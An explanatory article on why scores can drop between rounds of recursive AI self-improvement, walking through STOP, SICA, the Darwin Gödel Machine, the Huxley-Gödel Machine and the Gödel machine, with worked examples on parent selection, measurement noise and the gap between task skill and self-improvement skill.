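# Why performance can fall between rounds of AI self-improvement

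## How a self-improvement loop works and what its performance curve shows

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system produces a changed version of itself, that version produces the next one, and so on in rounds. The scores of real systems go down as well as up between rounds. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) built an early loop of this kind around a large language model and warned that improvement within a single run "need not be monotonic", meaning that a later version can score below an earlier one. They explained that a program that gets better at improving solutions to tasks may not get better at improving itself, and that scores depend partly on luck because a language model can answer the same request differently each time.

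The idea of self-improving machines is much older than language models. In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about machines that design more capable successors, and in 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are infeasible for a program whose behaviour depends on a language model, so current systems try a change, measure the result and decide what to keep, although the measurement can be misleading and the decision poor.

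A loop of this sort can either retrain the language model, which changes its weights (the numbers it learned in training), or rewrite the scaffold. The scaffold is the program around the model that determines which calls to make, which tools to use and which outputs to keep. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, sort the whole field by this distinction, and note that "harness" is now a common name for the scaffold. STOP rewrites only the scaffold, so every gain has to come from prompting the model differently, calling it more often, or choosing better among its answers.

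### The STOP algorithm

STOP works on tasks of a particular form. Each task consists of a starting solution s, which is a piece of code, and a utility u, a function that gives any solution a score. An improver I is a program that takes a solution and its utility, calls a language model L, and returns a new solution s′ that should score higher:

s′ = I(u, s, L)

To score the improver itself, Zelikman and colleagues run it on a set D of tasks and average the scores of the solutions it returns. They call this average the meta-utility:

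û(I) = (1/|D|) × the sum, over all tasks in D, of u(I(u, s, L))

An improver that returns solutions scoring 0.5, 0.55, 0.6, 0.65 and 0.7 on five tasks has a meta-utility of 0.6.

Now, an improver is itself a piece of code, and the meta-utility gives it a score. Improving an improver is therefore one more task of the same form, and the loop can hand the improver to itself. The first one, the seed improver I₀, is about twenty lines that the researchers wrote by hand. With the seed in charge, a round goes like this:

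1. The loop runs the current improver. Where a starting solution would normally go, it puts the improver's own source code, and where the task's utility would go, it puts the meta-utility û.
2. The improver sends the code and a description of the scoring function to the language model, tells the model that it is an expert programmer, and asks for several improved versions at once.
3. Each answer is a candidate improver. To score a candidate, û runs it on every task in D and averages the results.
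4. The improver returns the candidate with the highest score, and that candidate takes charge of the next round.

Each round computes Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L). The previous improver, Iₜ₋₁, appears twice because it is both the program making the improvement and the program being improved. The loop stops after a number of rounds fixed in advance and returns the last improver it made, even if an earlier one scored higher.

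In the code from the first version of the paper by Zelikman and colleagues, the seed improver compares new candidates only with one another, not with the current version. If every candidate is worse than the current version, the loop still adopts the best of them, so performance can fall. Some of the improvers that GPT-4 later wrote do include the starting solution in the comparison. One example, from the tenth round of a run, keeps a list of the three best solutions so far and starts that list with the original. Because the loop rewrites the improver's code, this safeguard may be present in some rounds and missing in others.

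The history of that tenth-round improver suggests what a round typically changes. The first edit made the temperature (a setting for how random the model's answers are) depend on the number of calls. The second added a rule for stopping early. The model didn't introduce separate phases for exploring new ideas and exploiting known good ones until the seventh step. Zelikman and colleagues observed that edits tended to become smaller and less inventive as the rounds went on.

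The meta-utility measures task skill, which is how well a version does on the tasks used to score it. A loop also needs self-improvement skill, the ability to produce good successors when a version works on its own code. Zelikman and colleagues relied on the intuition that the two skills go together, since an improver that does well on ordinary tasks is probably a well-made scaffold. They also defined a recursive score that would count both skills, but it takes more compute.

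Every candidate improver has to work through the tasks with its own model calls, and on the task described below a single round took about 3,000 calls to GPT-4. This pushes experimenters towards small sets of tasks. For large sets, there is a guarantee that with n independently drawn tasks, the meta-utility of every program of up to l characters lies within √((l ln|Σ| + ln(1/δ))/n) of its average over all possible tasks, with probability at least 1 − δ, where |Σ| is the size of the alphabet. For programs of 2,000 characters in an alphabet of 100, getting that gap down to 0.1 with 95% probability takes around 920,000 tasks. The bound covers the worst case over all programs of that length, so typical gaps should be far smaller, but it guarantees nothing useful for an experiment that averages five scores.

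### The parity experiment

The main test used a puzzle called learning parity with noise. Someone secretly picks some of the positions in a string of ten bits. The label of a string is 1 if it has an odd number of ones in those positions, and 0 otherwise. If the secret positions are 2, 5 and 9, then 0100100010 has three ones there and gets the label 1. The solver sees 100 labelled strings, a few of them with the wrong label, and has to predict the labels of new strings. Guessing would get 50% of them right. Linear algebra would find the secret positions if every label were correct. The wrong labels probably make the problem intractable for long strings, but ten bits allow only 1,024 possible choices of positions, so a decent program can find the answer in time.

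During improvement, the utility of a solution was its average accuracy on 20 independent instances of the puzzle. The set D held five identical copies of this one task. The same improver returns a different solution every time it runs, so five copies give five solutions whose utilities can be averaged. For the published curve, Zelikman and colleagues scored each round's improver on 50 instances not used during improvement.

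With GPT-4, the mean score over five separate runs rose from a seed score of about 61% across one to three rounds of self-improvement. With two weaker models, the mean fell. The researchers added their warning about single runs when they reported the rising GPT-4 mean.

They also ran two baselines, ten times each. An improver that makes one attempt and never checks a score reached 57.7%, or 49.6% counting the attempts that crashed. A greedy iterative improver, which makes all the calls it can, keeps the best solution and repeats until the budget runs out, reached 64.2%, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The greedy baseline is the more telling comparison because it beats the seed by about three points without rewriting itself. A self-improved version with the same gain would have shown only that spending the budget helps.

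A transfer test gives better evidence that the rewriting found something useful. Zelikman and colleagues took one of the better improvers, produced after four rounds on the parity puzzle, and applied it without further changes to five other tasks.

| Task | Starting solution | Seed improver | Improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| String grid distance (build a string at a given distance from another) | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
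| Modified quadratic assignment (match facilities to locations) | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| 3SAT (find true/false values that satisfy a list of conditions) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Maxcut (split a network in two, cutting as much as possible) | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The improver beat the seed on all five tasks, by 1.5 points on quadratic assignment and by 53.9 on 3SAT. While rewriting the improver, the language model saw only a template with blanks for the task and the solution, not the parity puzzle itself, so a trick specific to parity is unlikely to explain the gains. However, the table covers one hand-picked improver and reports only its task skill, not whether it was any better than the seed at producing a successor.

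The STOP results date from 2023 and used the March version of that year's GPT-4. Newer models have long superseded it, so the percentages don't show what a loop can reach today. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later scaffold-rewriting system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, started at 60.0% on a set of 60 hard software tasks and ended at 86.7%. The structure of STOP's loop is still relevant, as are the ways that structure allows performance to fall.

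### Which version becomes the next parent

The version that does the rewriting is called the parent, and the version it produces is its child. A lineage is the chain of parents and children that leads to a given version. Systems differ a good deal in how they choose the next parent in each round.

STOP keeps only one improver at a time and always uses the latest version to produce the next, even if it is worse than the one before. Zelikman and colleagues listed this as a limitation of their method and suggested that keeping a population of improvers might work better.

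*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes SICA, a language model with tools for editing files and running commands that it uses to rewrite its own codebase. SICA stores every version with its benchmark results, and the version with the highest utility so far writes the next one. A failed version stays on record as an example of what to avoid but does no further rewriting.

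"Best" has a special meaning here, since the utility mixes accuracy with cost and speed:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 s)

The cost and time terms are calculated per problem and cannot fall below zero, and a timeout halves the total utility. In a hypothetical case, one version solves 50% of problems at $2 and 120 seconds each, for a utility of 0.60. Another solves 54% at $3.50 and 150 seconds each, for a utility of about 0.56. SICA makes the first version the parent. On a plot of accuracy alone, its best-so-far rule would appear to have chosen the worse agent, although it correctly chose the one with the higher utility.

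The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe, draws its parents at random from an archive. The archive holds every version that runs and can still edit code, including versions that scored worse than their parents. The chance of drawing a version is proportional to

1/(1 + exp(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is its benchmark score and n the number of working children it already has. The first factor favours high scorers and the second favours versions that the search has neglected. A version that scores 50% and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that scores 30% and has none gets about 0.12, and so is slightly more likely to become a parent.

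The 0.5 in the formula is a fixed midpoint, so the formula gets worse at separating stronger versions from weaker ones as scores climb. The first factor is 1.65 times as large for a version at 55% as for one at 45%, but only 1.03 times as large for a version at 90% as for one at 80%. Two successors address this by letting the midpoint move. *Hyperagents* (2026) recomputes it from the current scores, and *RSI-Opt* (2026), a system for improving the training of models, uses the median score of the archive.

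Zhang and colleagues also compared the three kinds of rule within one system, which is more informative than comparing STOP, SICA and the DGM, as those differ in nearly everything else. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, the starting agent scored 20.0%. The score reached 23.0% when the system always built on the latest working version, 39.7% when it always built on the best version, as SICA does, and 50.0% when it drew from the archive. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the starting agent scored 14.0% and the three rules reached 14.0%, 30.0% and 38.0%, in the same order. Three repeats of the archive rule on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its eight-point lead over the best-version rule is probably not luck. The evidence is weaker for SWE-bench, where a single DGM run takes about two weeks.

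Two ancestors of the DGM's best agent on SWE-bench, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A rule that kept only the best agent so far would have discarded both, but the DGM kept them available. A drop between rounds can therefore be a step toward a later gain, though the score at the time doesn't show whether it is.

### Four curves that look alike

"Performance by round" can mean at least four things, and much confusion about whether a system got worse comes from mistaking one for another.

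The first curve is the true score of the current version, which is the average it would get over endless repeated runs. Nobody can observe this. The second is the measured score, which comes from the runs actually made and equals the true score plus an error that may be positive or negative. The third is the best measured score so far. Because it is the maximum of all measured scores up to the current round, it cannot fall, even if the loop produces nothing but noise. The fourth is the mean over several runs of the same experiment. It rises whenever the runs that gained in a round gained more in total than the others lost.

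Here is an invented example with three runs of a loop that always builds on its latest version. Scores are in percent.

| | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, measured | 60 | 66 | 63 | 70 | 71 |
| Run B, measured | 60 | 58 | 67 | 70 | 67 |
| Run C, measured | 60 | 65 | 68 | 64 | 72 |
| Mean of the three runs | 60 | 63 | 66 | 68 | 70 |
| Run B, best so far | 60 | 60 | 67 | 70 | 70 |
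| Run B, true score | 60 | 61 | 64 | 64 | 66 |

The mean rises in every round, but each time one of the runs falls: first B, then A, then C, then B again. These drops don't show in the fourth row, which gives only the mean.

Run B's true score never falls. Both of its measured drops are measurement errors, and so is its rise from 67 to 70 in round 3, when the true score did not change. The best-so-far row is also misleading, because it shows 70 for a version whose true score is 64. A loop that chose parents by this row would return to the round 3 version and discard the round 4 version, whose true score is two points higher.

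The two reasons Zelikman and colleagues gave affect different rows of such a table. A version that is good at tasks but poor at rewriting itself can produce a worse one, which lowers the true score. Randomness in the model's answers changes the measured score even when the true score stays the same. It can also lower the next true score, if a lucky measured score makes the loop choose the wrong candidate.

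Published figures show all of these curves, sometimes on the same axes. STOP's curve is a mean over five runs. The 2023 caption stated that with GPT-4 the method "monotonically improves mean downstream performance" (the later version replaces "monotonically" with "consistently"). This is compatible with the warning in the text, which is about single runs. The error bars show one standard error of the mean. With five runs, the standard deviation between runs is √5, or about 2.2, times as large, so individual runs vary much more around the line than the bars suggest.

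Robeyns and colleagues plot SICA's results on mathematics and science questions with separate lines for the mean accuracy of each version and the best so far. The DGM's progress plot has three lines: the average score of all working agents, the best score in the archive, and the lineage of the eventual winner. The researchers could draw the lineage line only after the run, by tracing back from the winner, so it was bound to end high.

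A more recent loop shows how much a best-so-far curve can leave out. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a system called AIDE² for eight days, in which a fixed, human-designed agent repeatedly rewrote the best research agent found so far. The system made 99 proposals and accepted seven, raising the best agent's grade from 0.703 to 0.778. A plot of that grade shows only the seven increases and omits the other 92 proposals, including one that scored 0.565. On four benchmarks that were not used for selection, the agents from steps 47 and 85 both beat the original, which is good evidence of a real gain. But the agent from step 85 did worse than the one from step 47 on two of the four, even though its grade in the loop was higher.

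The gap between the latest score and the best so far is also wide in loops that change the model's training. In *RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026), four AI agents repeatedly designed training data for a fixed target model on six benchmarks. In 58.33% of the 24 settings, the agent later beat its first valid attempt. Of the searches that continued after their best score, 78.26% ended on a lower one and the rest matched it. None could have ended higher, by definition, so the more informative result is how rarely the best attempt came last. The percentage corresponds to 18 of 23 searches, which would leave only one of the 24 that stopped at its peak. Chance alone would produce some of this pattern, since the last of five equally good attempts would score highest only one time in five. The agents could choose which trained model to submit at the end, whereas a loop that returns its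 latest version, as STOP does, would have returned a weaker model whenever the score had fallen.

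## Why the best improver of tasks may be a poor improver of itself

The meta-utility measures how well an improver does in one step of ordinary work on tasks, but an improver running the loop has to rewrite its own source code. Zelikman and colleagues list this difference among the limitations of their method.

They also describe a possible extension where an improver works on each task several times in a row before the final scoring. That would reward improvers that can build on their own output, but the output would still be task solutions. An improver's skill at improving itself shows only in the quality of the next version, which replaces the improver as soon as it is written.

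### One program, two jobs

Two intuitions support choosing an improver by its task skill: a good improver of tasks is probably a well-made scaffold, and selecting for gains in a single round may also favour gains over many rounds.

A well-made scaffold may be good at improving both tasks and itself, because the same code does both jobs with the same language model. Many of GPT-4's edits were general ones, such as keeping several good solutions or stopping early, which could help with a parity solver and an improver alike. The rise in mean performance with GPT-4 and the transfer to five other tasks both fit this. But all five tasks were to write short programs that solve puzzles, and none was to write a better improver.

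An improver is longer than a typical task solution. The starting solution for the string grid distance task is a two-line function that returns its input, while the seed improver has about twenty lines and the improver from the transfer test has about fifty. This difference in length mattered in the experiments with GPT-3.5, a weaker model. Some of the improvers it wrote replaced strings at random, with a low probability for each line, which did little harm to short task solutions but damaged the improver's own code. If each line has a 2% chance of damage, a five-line solution stays intact 90% of the time, but a fifty-line improver only 36% of the time. The meta-utility would reflect the small harm to task solutions but not the larger harm to the improver.

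The seed improver also can't return a program longer than the language model can write in one response, because it takes each new program from a single response. A puzzle solver never gets near that limit, but an improver that grows every round might. Improvers that assemble a program from several calls to the model can exceed it.

An improver also has to deal with self-reference when it works on itself. Its code contains the text of a prompt, with a blank for the code to be improved. The model therefore receives a prompt that quotes another prompt, and has to edit the quoted one without confusing it with its own instructions. This problem doesn't arise with a parity solver, which contains no prompt. Zelikman and colleagues kept the seed's prompt simple partly because of these nested references.

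Finally, a change to a task solution affects its score immediately, but a change in how an improver handles improver code has no effect until that improver is used as the active improver and produces a child. The full effect may take another generation to appear. The loop has to accept or reject the edit before any of this happens.

A search that always takes the largest immediate gain can miss a route that scores lower at first but ends higher, so the intuition about single rounds looks weaker. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent on SWE-bench had two ancestors that scored below their parents. GPT-4 proposed scaffolds that use simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse solution to reach a better one later.

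### A two-skill model

A simple model shows how much this difference can lower later scores. Each version has a true task score, a, and an expected change in that score per round, b, as the version and its descendants rewrite themselves. If b stays the same down the lineage, the expected score after k more rounds is a + kb.

Take a seed with a = 40 that produces three children.

| Child | Score now | Change per round | After 1 more round | After 2 | After 3 |
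|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 46 | +2 | 48 | 50 | 52 |
| Y | 43 | +8 | 51 | 59 | 67 |
| Z | 47 | −3 | 44 | 41 | 38 |

A loop that chooses by task score picks Z, whose score then falls from 47 to 44 to 41. Y starts with the lowest score of the three but would have risen from 43 to 51 to 59. Two rounds after the choice, the loop scores 18 points lower than it would have with Y. Its score is still one point above the seed's, so comparing only the first and last versions would show a small improvement.

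Z is the best choice if the loop stops now, but Y is if there is one more round. So a version's value depends on how many rounds remain, which a single task score can't reflect.

Measuring b over one round wouldn't be enough either, because b can change. Suppose X's line also gets better at rewriting itself, so its gains are 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14 points. After five rounds, X's line reaches 86, while Y's steady gains take it to 83. Y is ahead in each of the first four rounds, so a test of four rounds or fewer would have favored Y.

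The example of the three children is deliberately unfavourable, since the child with the highest task score has the worst b. If the two skills tend to go together, choosing by task score does better than choosing at random, but performance can still fall. Suppose a and b are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.4, and b has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of three draws is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the best of three children by a gives an expected b of 0.4 × 5 × 0.85 = 1.7, against 4.2 for choosing by b directly. Now suppose the average child has a b of −3, which is plausible if most edits to working code make it worse. Choosing by a then gives an expected b of −1.3, so the loop would decline even though the two skills are correlated.

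### When a round can lower the score

A negative b needs an explanation, because a loop can avoid getting worse by keeping the parent unless a child is truly better. The next true score is then the larger of the parent's and the best child's, so it can never fall, and Z would stay at 47 permanently. Poor self-improvement skill alone therefore produces a stall. It can produce a fall only if the loop also has no fallback to the parent, or uses a score that measures the wrong thing or is so noisy that a worse child can look better.

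STOP's seed improver lacks the fallback, since it chooses only among the model's new answers. In the code that Zelikman and colleagues published, the improver that did well in the transfer test also lacks it. That improver scores the original solution, but uses the score only to adjust the temperature of later calls, and then returns the best of the new answers.

This gap does little harm on tasks, which probably explains how a strong improver could have it. The starting solutions in the transfer test scored between 0% and 50%, so a new answer had a good chance of beating them. If each candidate has a 60% chance of beating the starting solution, all five candidates fail only about 1% of the time, and a fallback is hardly ever needed. When the improver works on its own code, the starting version has already been through selection and is harder to beat. If each candidate has only a 5% chance,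 all five fail 77% of the time, and without a fallback the improver has to return one of them. A fallback therefore adds almost nothing to the meta-utility, even though the self-improvement loop badly needs one, and the problem gets worse as the improvers get better.

Including the original among the candidates doesn't always prevent an improver from accepting a worse solution, because that also depends on the acceptance rule. One of the annealing scaffolds that GPT-4 wrote includes the original but accepts a solution that is worse by d with probability exp(−d/T), where T starts at 1. Utilities run from 0 to 1, so at that setting it accepts a loss of ten percentage points about 90% of the time. Many of the scaffolds GPT-4 proposed were never used as the improver in a run, and this may have been one of them.

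A loop that keeps the parent unless the score rises can still get worse if the score is wrong. In an early version of the parity task, Zelikman and colleagues computed accuracy by counting the predictions that matched the labels and dividing by the number of test strings. Some generated code returned its predictions in an array of an unexpected shape, which produced an accuracy of more than 1,000%. The software probably compared every prediction with every label. With 20 test strings, that makes 400 comparisons. About half would match by chance, and 200 matches divided by 20 strings is 1,000%. The loop would have replaced a perfect solver with one that guesses.

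Even when the fallback works and the task score is accurate, the fallback protects only task skill. A loop that compares Z with the seed will accept Z, because 47 is more than 40. The loop then has a version that can't improve itself, and it has lost the seed, which could produce Y. The performance curve still looks healthy, with a seven-point gain followed by a plateau. Self-improvement skill has collapsed, but the curve would look the same if the system had reached the limit of what its language model can do.

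### Scoring an improver of improvers

The obvious remedy is to score self-improvement skill directly, but that skill is hard to define without circularity. A good improver of improvers is one that produces good improvers. If "good" again includes being good at improving improvers, the definition relies on the term it is meant to define.

In an appendix, Zelikman and colleagues give a definition that avoids this by using maximisers instead of improvers. A maximiser M needs no starting solution. It takes a utility u and returns a solution M(u) that should score highly. The two forms are equivalent, because a maximiser becomes an improver if it ignores the starting solution it is given, and an improver can serve as a maximiser if the task description includes a starting solution. The ordinary score of a maximiser, ũ(M), is the average utility of the solutions it finds on a set of tasks.

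The recursive score works by flipping a coin that lands heads with probability λ. On heads, M gets its ordinary task score. On tails, M has to produce a new maximiser, with the recursive score itself as the goal, and the coin decides again how to score the result:

u^λ(M) = ũ(M) with probability λ, and u^λ(M(u^λ)) with probability 1 − λ

This looks circular, but it works like a recursive program with a stopping condition, since each flip may end the chain. Write M₁ for the maximiser that M produces, M₂ for the one that M₁ produces, and so on. The expected score is then

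λ ũ(M) + λ(1 − λ) ũ(M₁) + λ(1 − λ)² ũ(M₂) + …

With λ = 0.5, the version's own task skill gets half the weight, its child's skill gets a quarter and its grandchild's gets an eighth. A smaller λ moves weight towards later generations.

In the two-skill model the sum is a + b(1 − λ)/λ, because (1 − λ)/λ is the average number of tails before the first heads. At λ = 0.5 that number is 1, so X, Y and Z score 48, 51 and 44. Z scores highest when λ is above 5/6, X when it is between 2/3 and 5/6, and Y when it is below 2/3. Choosing λ means deciding how far ahead to look, which the model doesn't determine.

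The chain's average length, 1/λ, understates the computation because it leaves out the work inside each link. To produce a new maximiser, M has to compare candidates by their recursive scores, and computing each score starts with another coin flip. If M compares five candidates, each tails leads to six more evaluations, five for the candidates and one for the winner. The expected number of evaluations is finite only if 6(1 − λ) is less than 1, so λ has to be above 5/6. In the example, that is exactly the range in which Z still gets the best recursive score. A time limit would cut the calculation short, but the result would then depend on the limit.

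Zelikman and colleagues also warn that reaching a fixed point doesn't show that the search has found the best program. If a program returns an exact copy of itself when the goal is u^λ, further rounds change nothing, but the program could just as well be a minimiser as a maximiser. A perfect minimiser looks for the program with the lowest recursive score, and it can return itself because its own score is about the lowest there is. A perfect maximiser can return itself for the opposite reason. Only the choice of seed makes the loop favour one over the other.

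STOP found a milder version of this problem with GPT-3.5. When most of the proposed improvers made their input worse, one that accidentally returned its input unchanged could get the highest score. Given its own code, such an improver returns it unchanged, so the run stops improving. Only three of the 25 runs gained at least 3%.

A fixed point can also be a perfectly good program. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed an older example in "Recursion, Magic", an essay from the debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson, an economist. An optimising compiler translates source code into machine code that runs fast, and since a compiler is a program too, it can compile itself. The result is a faster compiler. But it applies the same optimisations as before, so compiling the source a second time gives the same machine code again. The compiler may be excellent at its task, and its b is zero after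 one round, because running faster doesn't help it discover new optimisations. (Compilers that use data from earlier runs are a partial exception, since new data can change their output.)

### The Gödel machine

The Gödel machine was meant to rule out harmful rewrites altogether. As Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, sets it out, the machine has a single life that ends at time T, and its utility is the total reward it can expect from now until then:

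u = E[r(now) + … + r(T)], given the current state of the machine and its environment

The initial software contains an ordinary problem solver, a proof searcher and a list of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the software itself, the costs and rewards, and whatever is known about the environment. The machine then works as follows:

1. While the problem solver deals with the environment, the proof searcher generates candidate rewrites and tries to prove theorems about them.
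2. It looks for a theorem of one particular form: running this rewrite now gives a higher expected utility than leaving the software as it is.
3. When it finds such a proof, and enough time remains to act on it, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

If the software is left as it is, it keeps searching and might find a better rewrite later. To be accepted, a rewrite therefore has to be better than continuing to search, not just better than the current software. Schmidhuber calls the accepted rewrites globally optimal in this sense, provided that the axioms are consistent.

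The theorem also removes the circularity that the coin flip was designed to handle. The machine needs no separate score for self-improvement skill, or for skill at improving that skill, because all such skill counts through its effect on future reward. If a Gödel machine had to choose among X, Y and Z and could prove the figures in the table, it would compare whole lines. It would choose Y with several rounds left and Z if its lifetime were about to end. In some environments it might delete its own proof searcher. Schmidhuber's example is a task that rewards repeating one simple action as quickly as possible forever, where the ability to improve further is only a burden.

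The guarantee covers expected utility, not each observed score. Suppose a rewrite makes the machine try an experiment that lowers its reward by 2 units and has a 30% chance of earning 20. The expected gain is 0.3 × 20 − 2 = 4, so the rewrite is worth making, yet seven times out of ten the machine ends up 2 units worse off. The machine may also plan for a period of low reward. Schmidhuber imagines one with a life of 100 years that spends ten of them building faster hardware, because the expected total is higher that way. Its reward could be low for that decade even though it made no mistake. Even an ideal self-improver can therefore score lower from one round to the next. The expectation is also only as good as the axioms about the environment.

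To keep its guarantee, the machine has to ignore every improvement it can't prove. In any consistent system of axioms that includes arithmetic, some true statements can't be proved, and many others have proofs too long to find in the time available. For a scaffold around a language model, a useful theorem would have to state that a reworded prompt will lead the model to write better code, and nobody has axioms that imply this.

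Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, describe how recent coding agents have replaced proofs with benchmark scores. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can't test a lifelong strategy and then start again, because the test would take its whole lifetime. With coding agents, experimenters can run one agent on a software task, reset the environment, and run another on the same task. Repeatable tests make proof less necessary, but they measure an agent's current performance. Wang and colleagues object that benchmark scores ignore how a change affects later self-modifications. They propose clade-metaproductivity, which scores a version of an agent by the performance of its descendants.

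Tests can measure the longer-term effects of a change if the loop waits before judging it. Schmidhuber and colleagues built such a system in the 1990s, called the success-story algorithm. It lets a program modify itself and periodically checks whether reward has come in faster since each modification than before it. If not, it undoes the change. Suppose a program earns 100 units in its first 100 hours, modifies itself, and earns 80 in the next 100 hours. The algorithm would restore the earlier version. Because it counts all the reward that follows a modification, it can credit a change that helped only by making later improvements possible. However, it can't prove that a change will help in the future, and a bad change stays in force until the next check.

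At STOP's rate of about 3,000 language model calls per round, following each of X, Y and Z for two more rounds would take about 18,000 calls. Choosing the child with the highest task score takes no extra calls, because the loop already has the scores.

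## Measurements of task skill against self-improvement skill

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) uses the less resource-intensive method of favouring parents with high benchmark scores. Zhang and colleagues assume that a higher score on coding benchmarks means better coding ability, "and hence better ability to self-modify and self-improve".

The assumption is more plausible for the DGM than for STOP. In each round, a language model receives a fixed prompt with the parent's code and the log of a benchmark task the parent attempted, and it proposes one new feature, written like a GitHub issue. The parent then builds that feature into its own codebase. In a SWE-bench task, the agent also gets an issue and a codebase to edit, so the test closely resembles the work of self-modification. It doesn't measure skill at choosing what to change, which the DGM's agents can't improve by editing themselves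 because the prompt is outside the code they may edit.

### Freezing the rewriter

To find out how much self-modification contributed, Zhang and colleagues ran a version of the DGM in which the base agent wrote every change. New agents were still tested and added to the archive.

| | Agents rewrite themselves | Base agent does all the rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench (start: 20.0%) | 50.0% | 39.0% |
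| Best score on Polyglot (start: 14.0%) | 38.0% | 28.0% |
| Children that could still edit code (SWE-bench) | 51.3% | 32.5% |

The frozen version improved in the early rounds, then its gains tapered off. It gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with the DGM's 30, and 14 on Polyglot, compared with the DGM's 24. More than half of the DGM's gain on each benchmark was therefore possible without improving the rewriter.

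The last row comes closest to measuring self-improvement skill, since a child that can't edit code can't contribute to the loop. The percentages correspond to 41 and 26 working children over 80 rounds. Chance would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time if the children were independent, but they aren't, because children of the same parent share most of their code. The version without an archive, whose agents did rewrite themselves, also produced only 26 working children, so self-rewriting alone doesn't explain the better rate.

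The ablation compares the evolved agents, as a group, with the agent they came from. It doesn't test whether evolved agents with higher scores are better rewriters than those with lower scores, which choosing parents by score requires. The ablation could have produced the same result if rewriting skill had improved through edits unrelated to the scores.

### Scoring an agent by its descendants

Wang and colleagues tested this more specific claim while developing the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), a search method that chooses parents by how well their descendants perform. They treat the archive of agents as a tree. A search policy π selects which agent to modify or test next and, when the budget runs out, picks a final agent by some score. They measure the search by that agent's utility U, the share of tasks it solves.

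They define two measures of an agent's long-term value. Write T for the current tree, T_B for the tree when the budget runs out, and C(T_B, a) for the clade of agent a in that final tree. Global metaproductivity (GMP) is the expected utility of the agent that the policy would select from the whole tree if it modified a next:

GMP(T, a) = E[U(a*)], where a* is the highest-scoring agent in T_B

Clade-metaproductivity (CMP) limits the selection to a and its descendants:

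CMP(T, a) = E[U(a*)], where a* is the highest-scoring agent in C(T_B, a)

GMP includes effects on other branches. SICA's agents, for instance, can read the record of earlier versions, so a failed experiment in one branch can help an agent in another. Wang and colleagues consider GMP too broad to estimate in practice, so they use CMP instead.

In the two-skill model, with three rounds left and a final selection that always finds the best version, the children X, Y and Z have CMPs of 52, 67 and 47. Z's CMP is its own score, because its clade includes Z itself and all its descendants are worse. With no rounds left, every child's CMP would be its current score, so CMP depends on how many rounds remain as well as on how the search uses them.

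Theorem 1 in the HGM paper connects CMP to the Gödel machine. It states that access to exact CMP values is enough to implement a Gödel machine, in a simplified setting with these assumptions:

- Only the final agent's utility counts, and nothing earns reward before the end.
- An agent's expected result on a task doesn't depend on when the test takes place or on what happened before it.
- The machine knows the utility function, so it needs no tests, and its proofs cost nothing.
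- Each self-modification costs one unit of a finite budget, and the machine knows how much is left.

In the proof's setting, the machine repeatedly chooses between a parent and its newest child. The chosen agent serves as the next parent and writes another child. The search can never return to that agent's ancestors, so the final agent must come from its clade. Each option's CMP is therefore the expected final utility of choosing it, and an optimal machine chooses the option with the higher CMP, keeping the parent if they tie.

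An archive search can return to a neglected branch later, so choosing one agent doesn't rule out the others. The goal there is to maximise GMP, and CMP is only a guide to it. The theorem also requires exact CMP values, so it offers no guarantee for a search that estimates them from test results, as HGM does.

### The correlations

After each search had finished, Wang and colleagues calculated an empirical CMP for the agents in its tree. This is the highest measured score among an agent's descendants:

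empirical CMP(a) = the maximum, over all descendants of a, of (tasks passed / tasks attempted)

Unlike the theoretical CMP, this measure leaves out the agent's own score, which would otherwise help to predict itself. The test was how well each method's way of judging agents predicted this measure. SICA and the DGM judge an agent by its own benchmark score. HGM uses the pooled success rate of the agent's clade, corrected here to keep the answer from leaking into the prediction.

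Suppose agent A has two children, B and C. B passes 12 of 20 tasks and its child D passes 14 of 20, while C passes 9 of 20 and its child E passes 11 of 20. The empirical CMP of A is 70%, which is D's score. The corrected HGM estimate predicts this value from C and E alone, because it excludes A and the whole branch that contains D. C and E together have 20 passes out of 40, so the prediction is 50%.

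| Benchmark and weighting | SICA | DGM | HGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, weighted | 0.444 | 0.285 | 0.778 |
| SWE-bench, unweighted | 0.444 | 0.406 | 0.512 |
| Polyglot, weighted | 0.274 | 0.383 | 0.626 |
| Polyglot, unweighted | 0.274 | 0.357 | 0.873 |

The SWE-bench rows use 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people have checked. The weighted rows count each prediction in proportion to the number of test results behind it. In those rows, an agent's own score accounted for 8% to 20% of the variation in its best descendant's performance. Wang and colleagues call this weak link the Metaproductivity–Performance Mismatch.

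The size of HGM's advantage depends on the weighting. Without weights, HGM's 0.512 on SWE-bench is close to SICA's 0.444. The weights give the most influence to agents with large clades. These agents tend to be the oldest, and their clades overlap. On Polyglot, HGM leads by a wide margin with or without weights.

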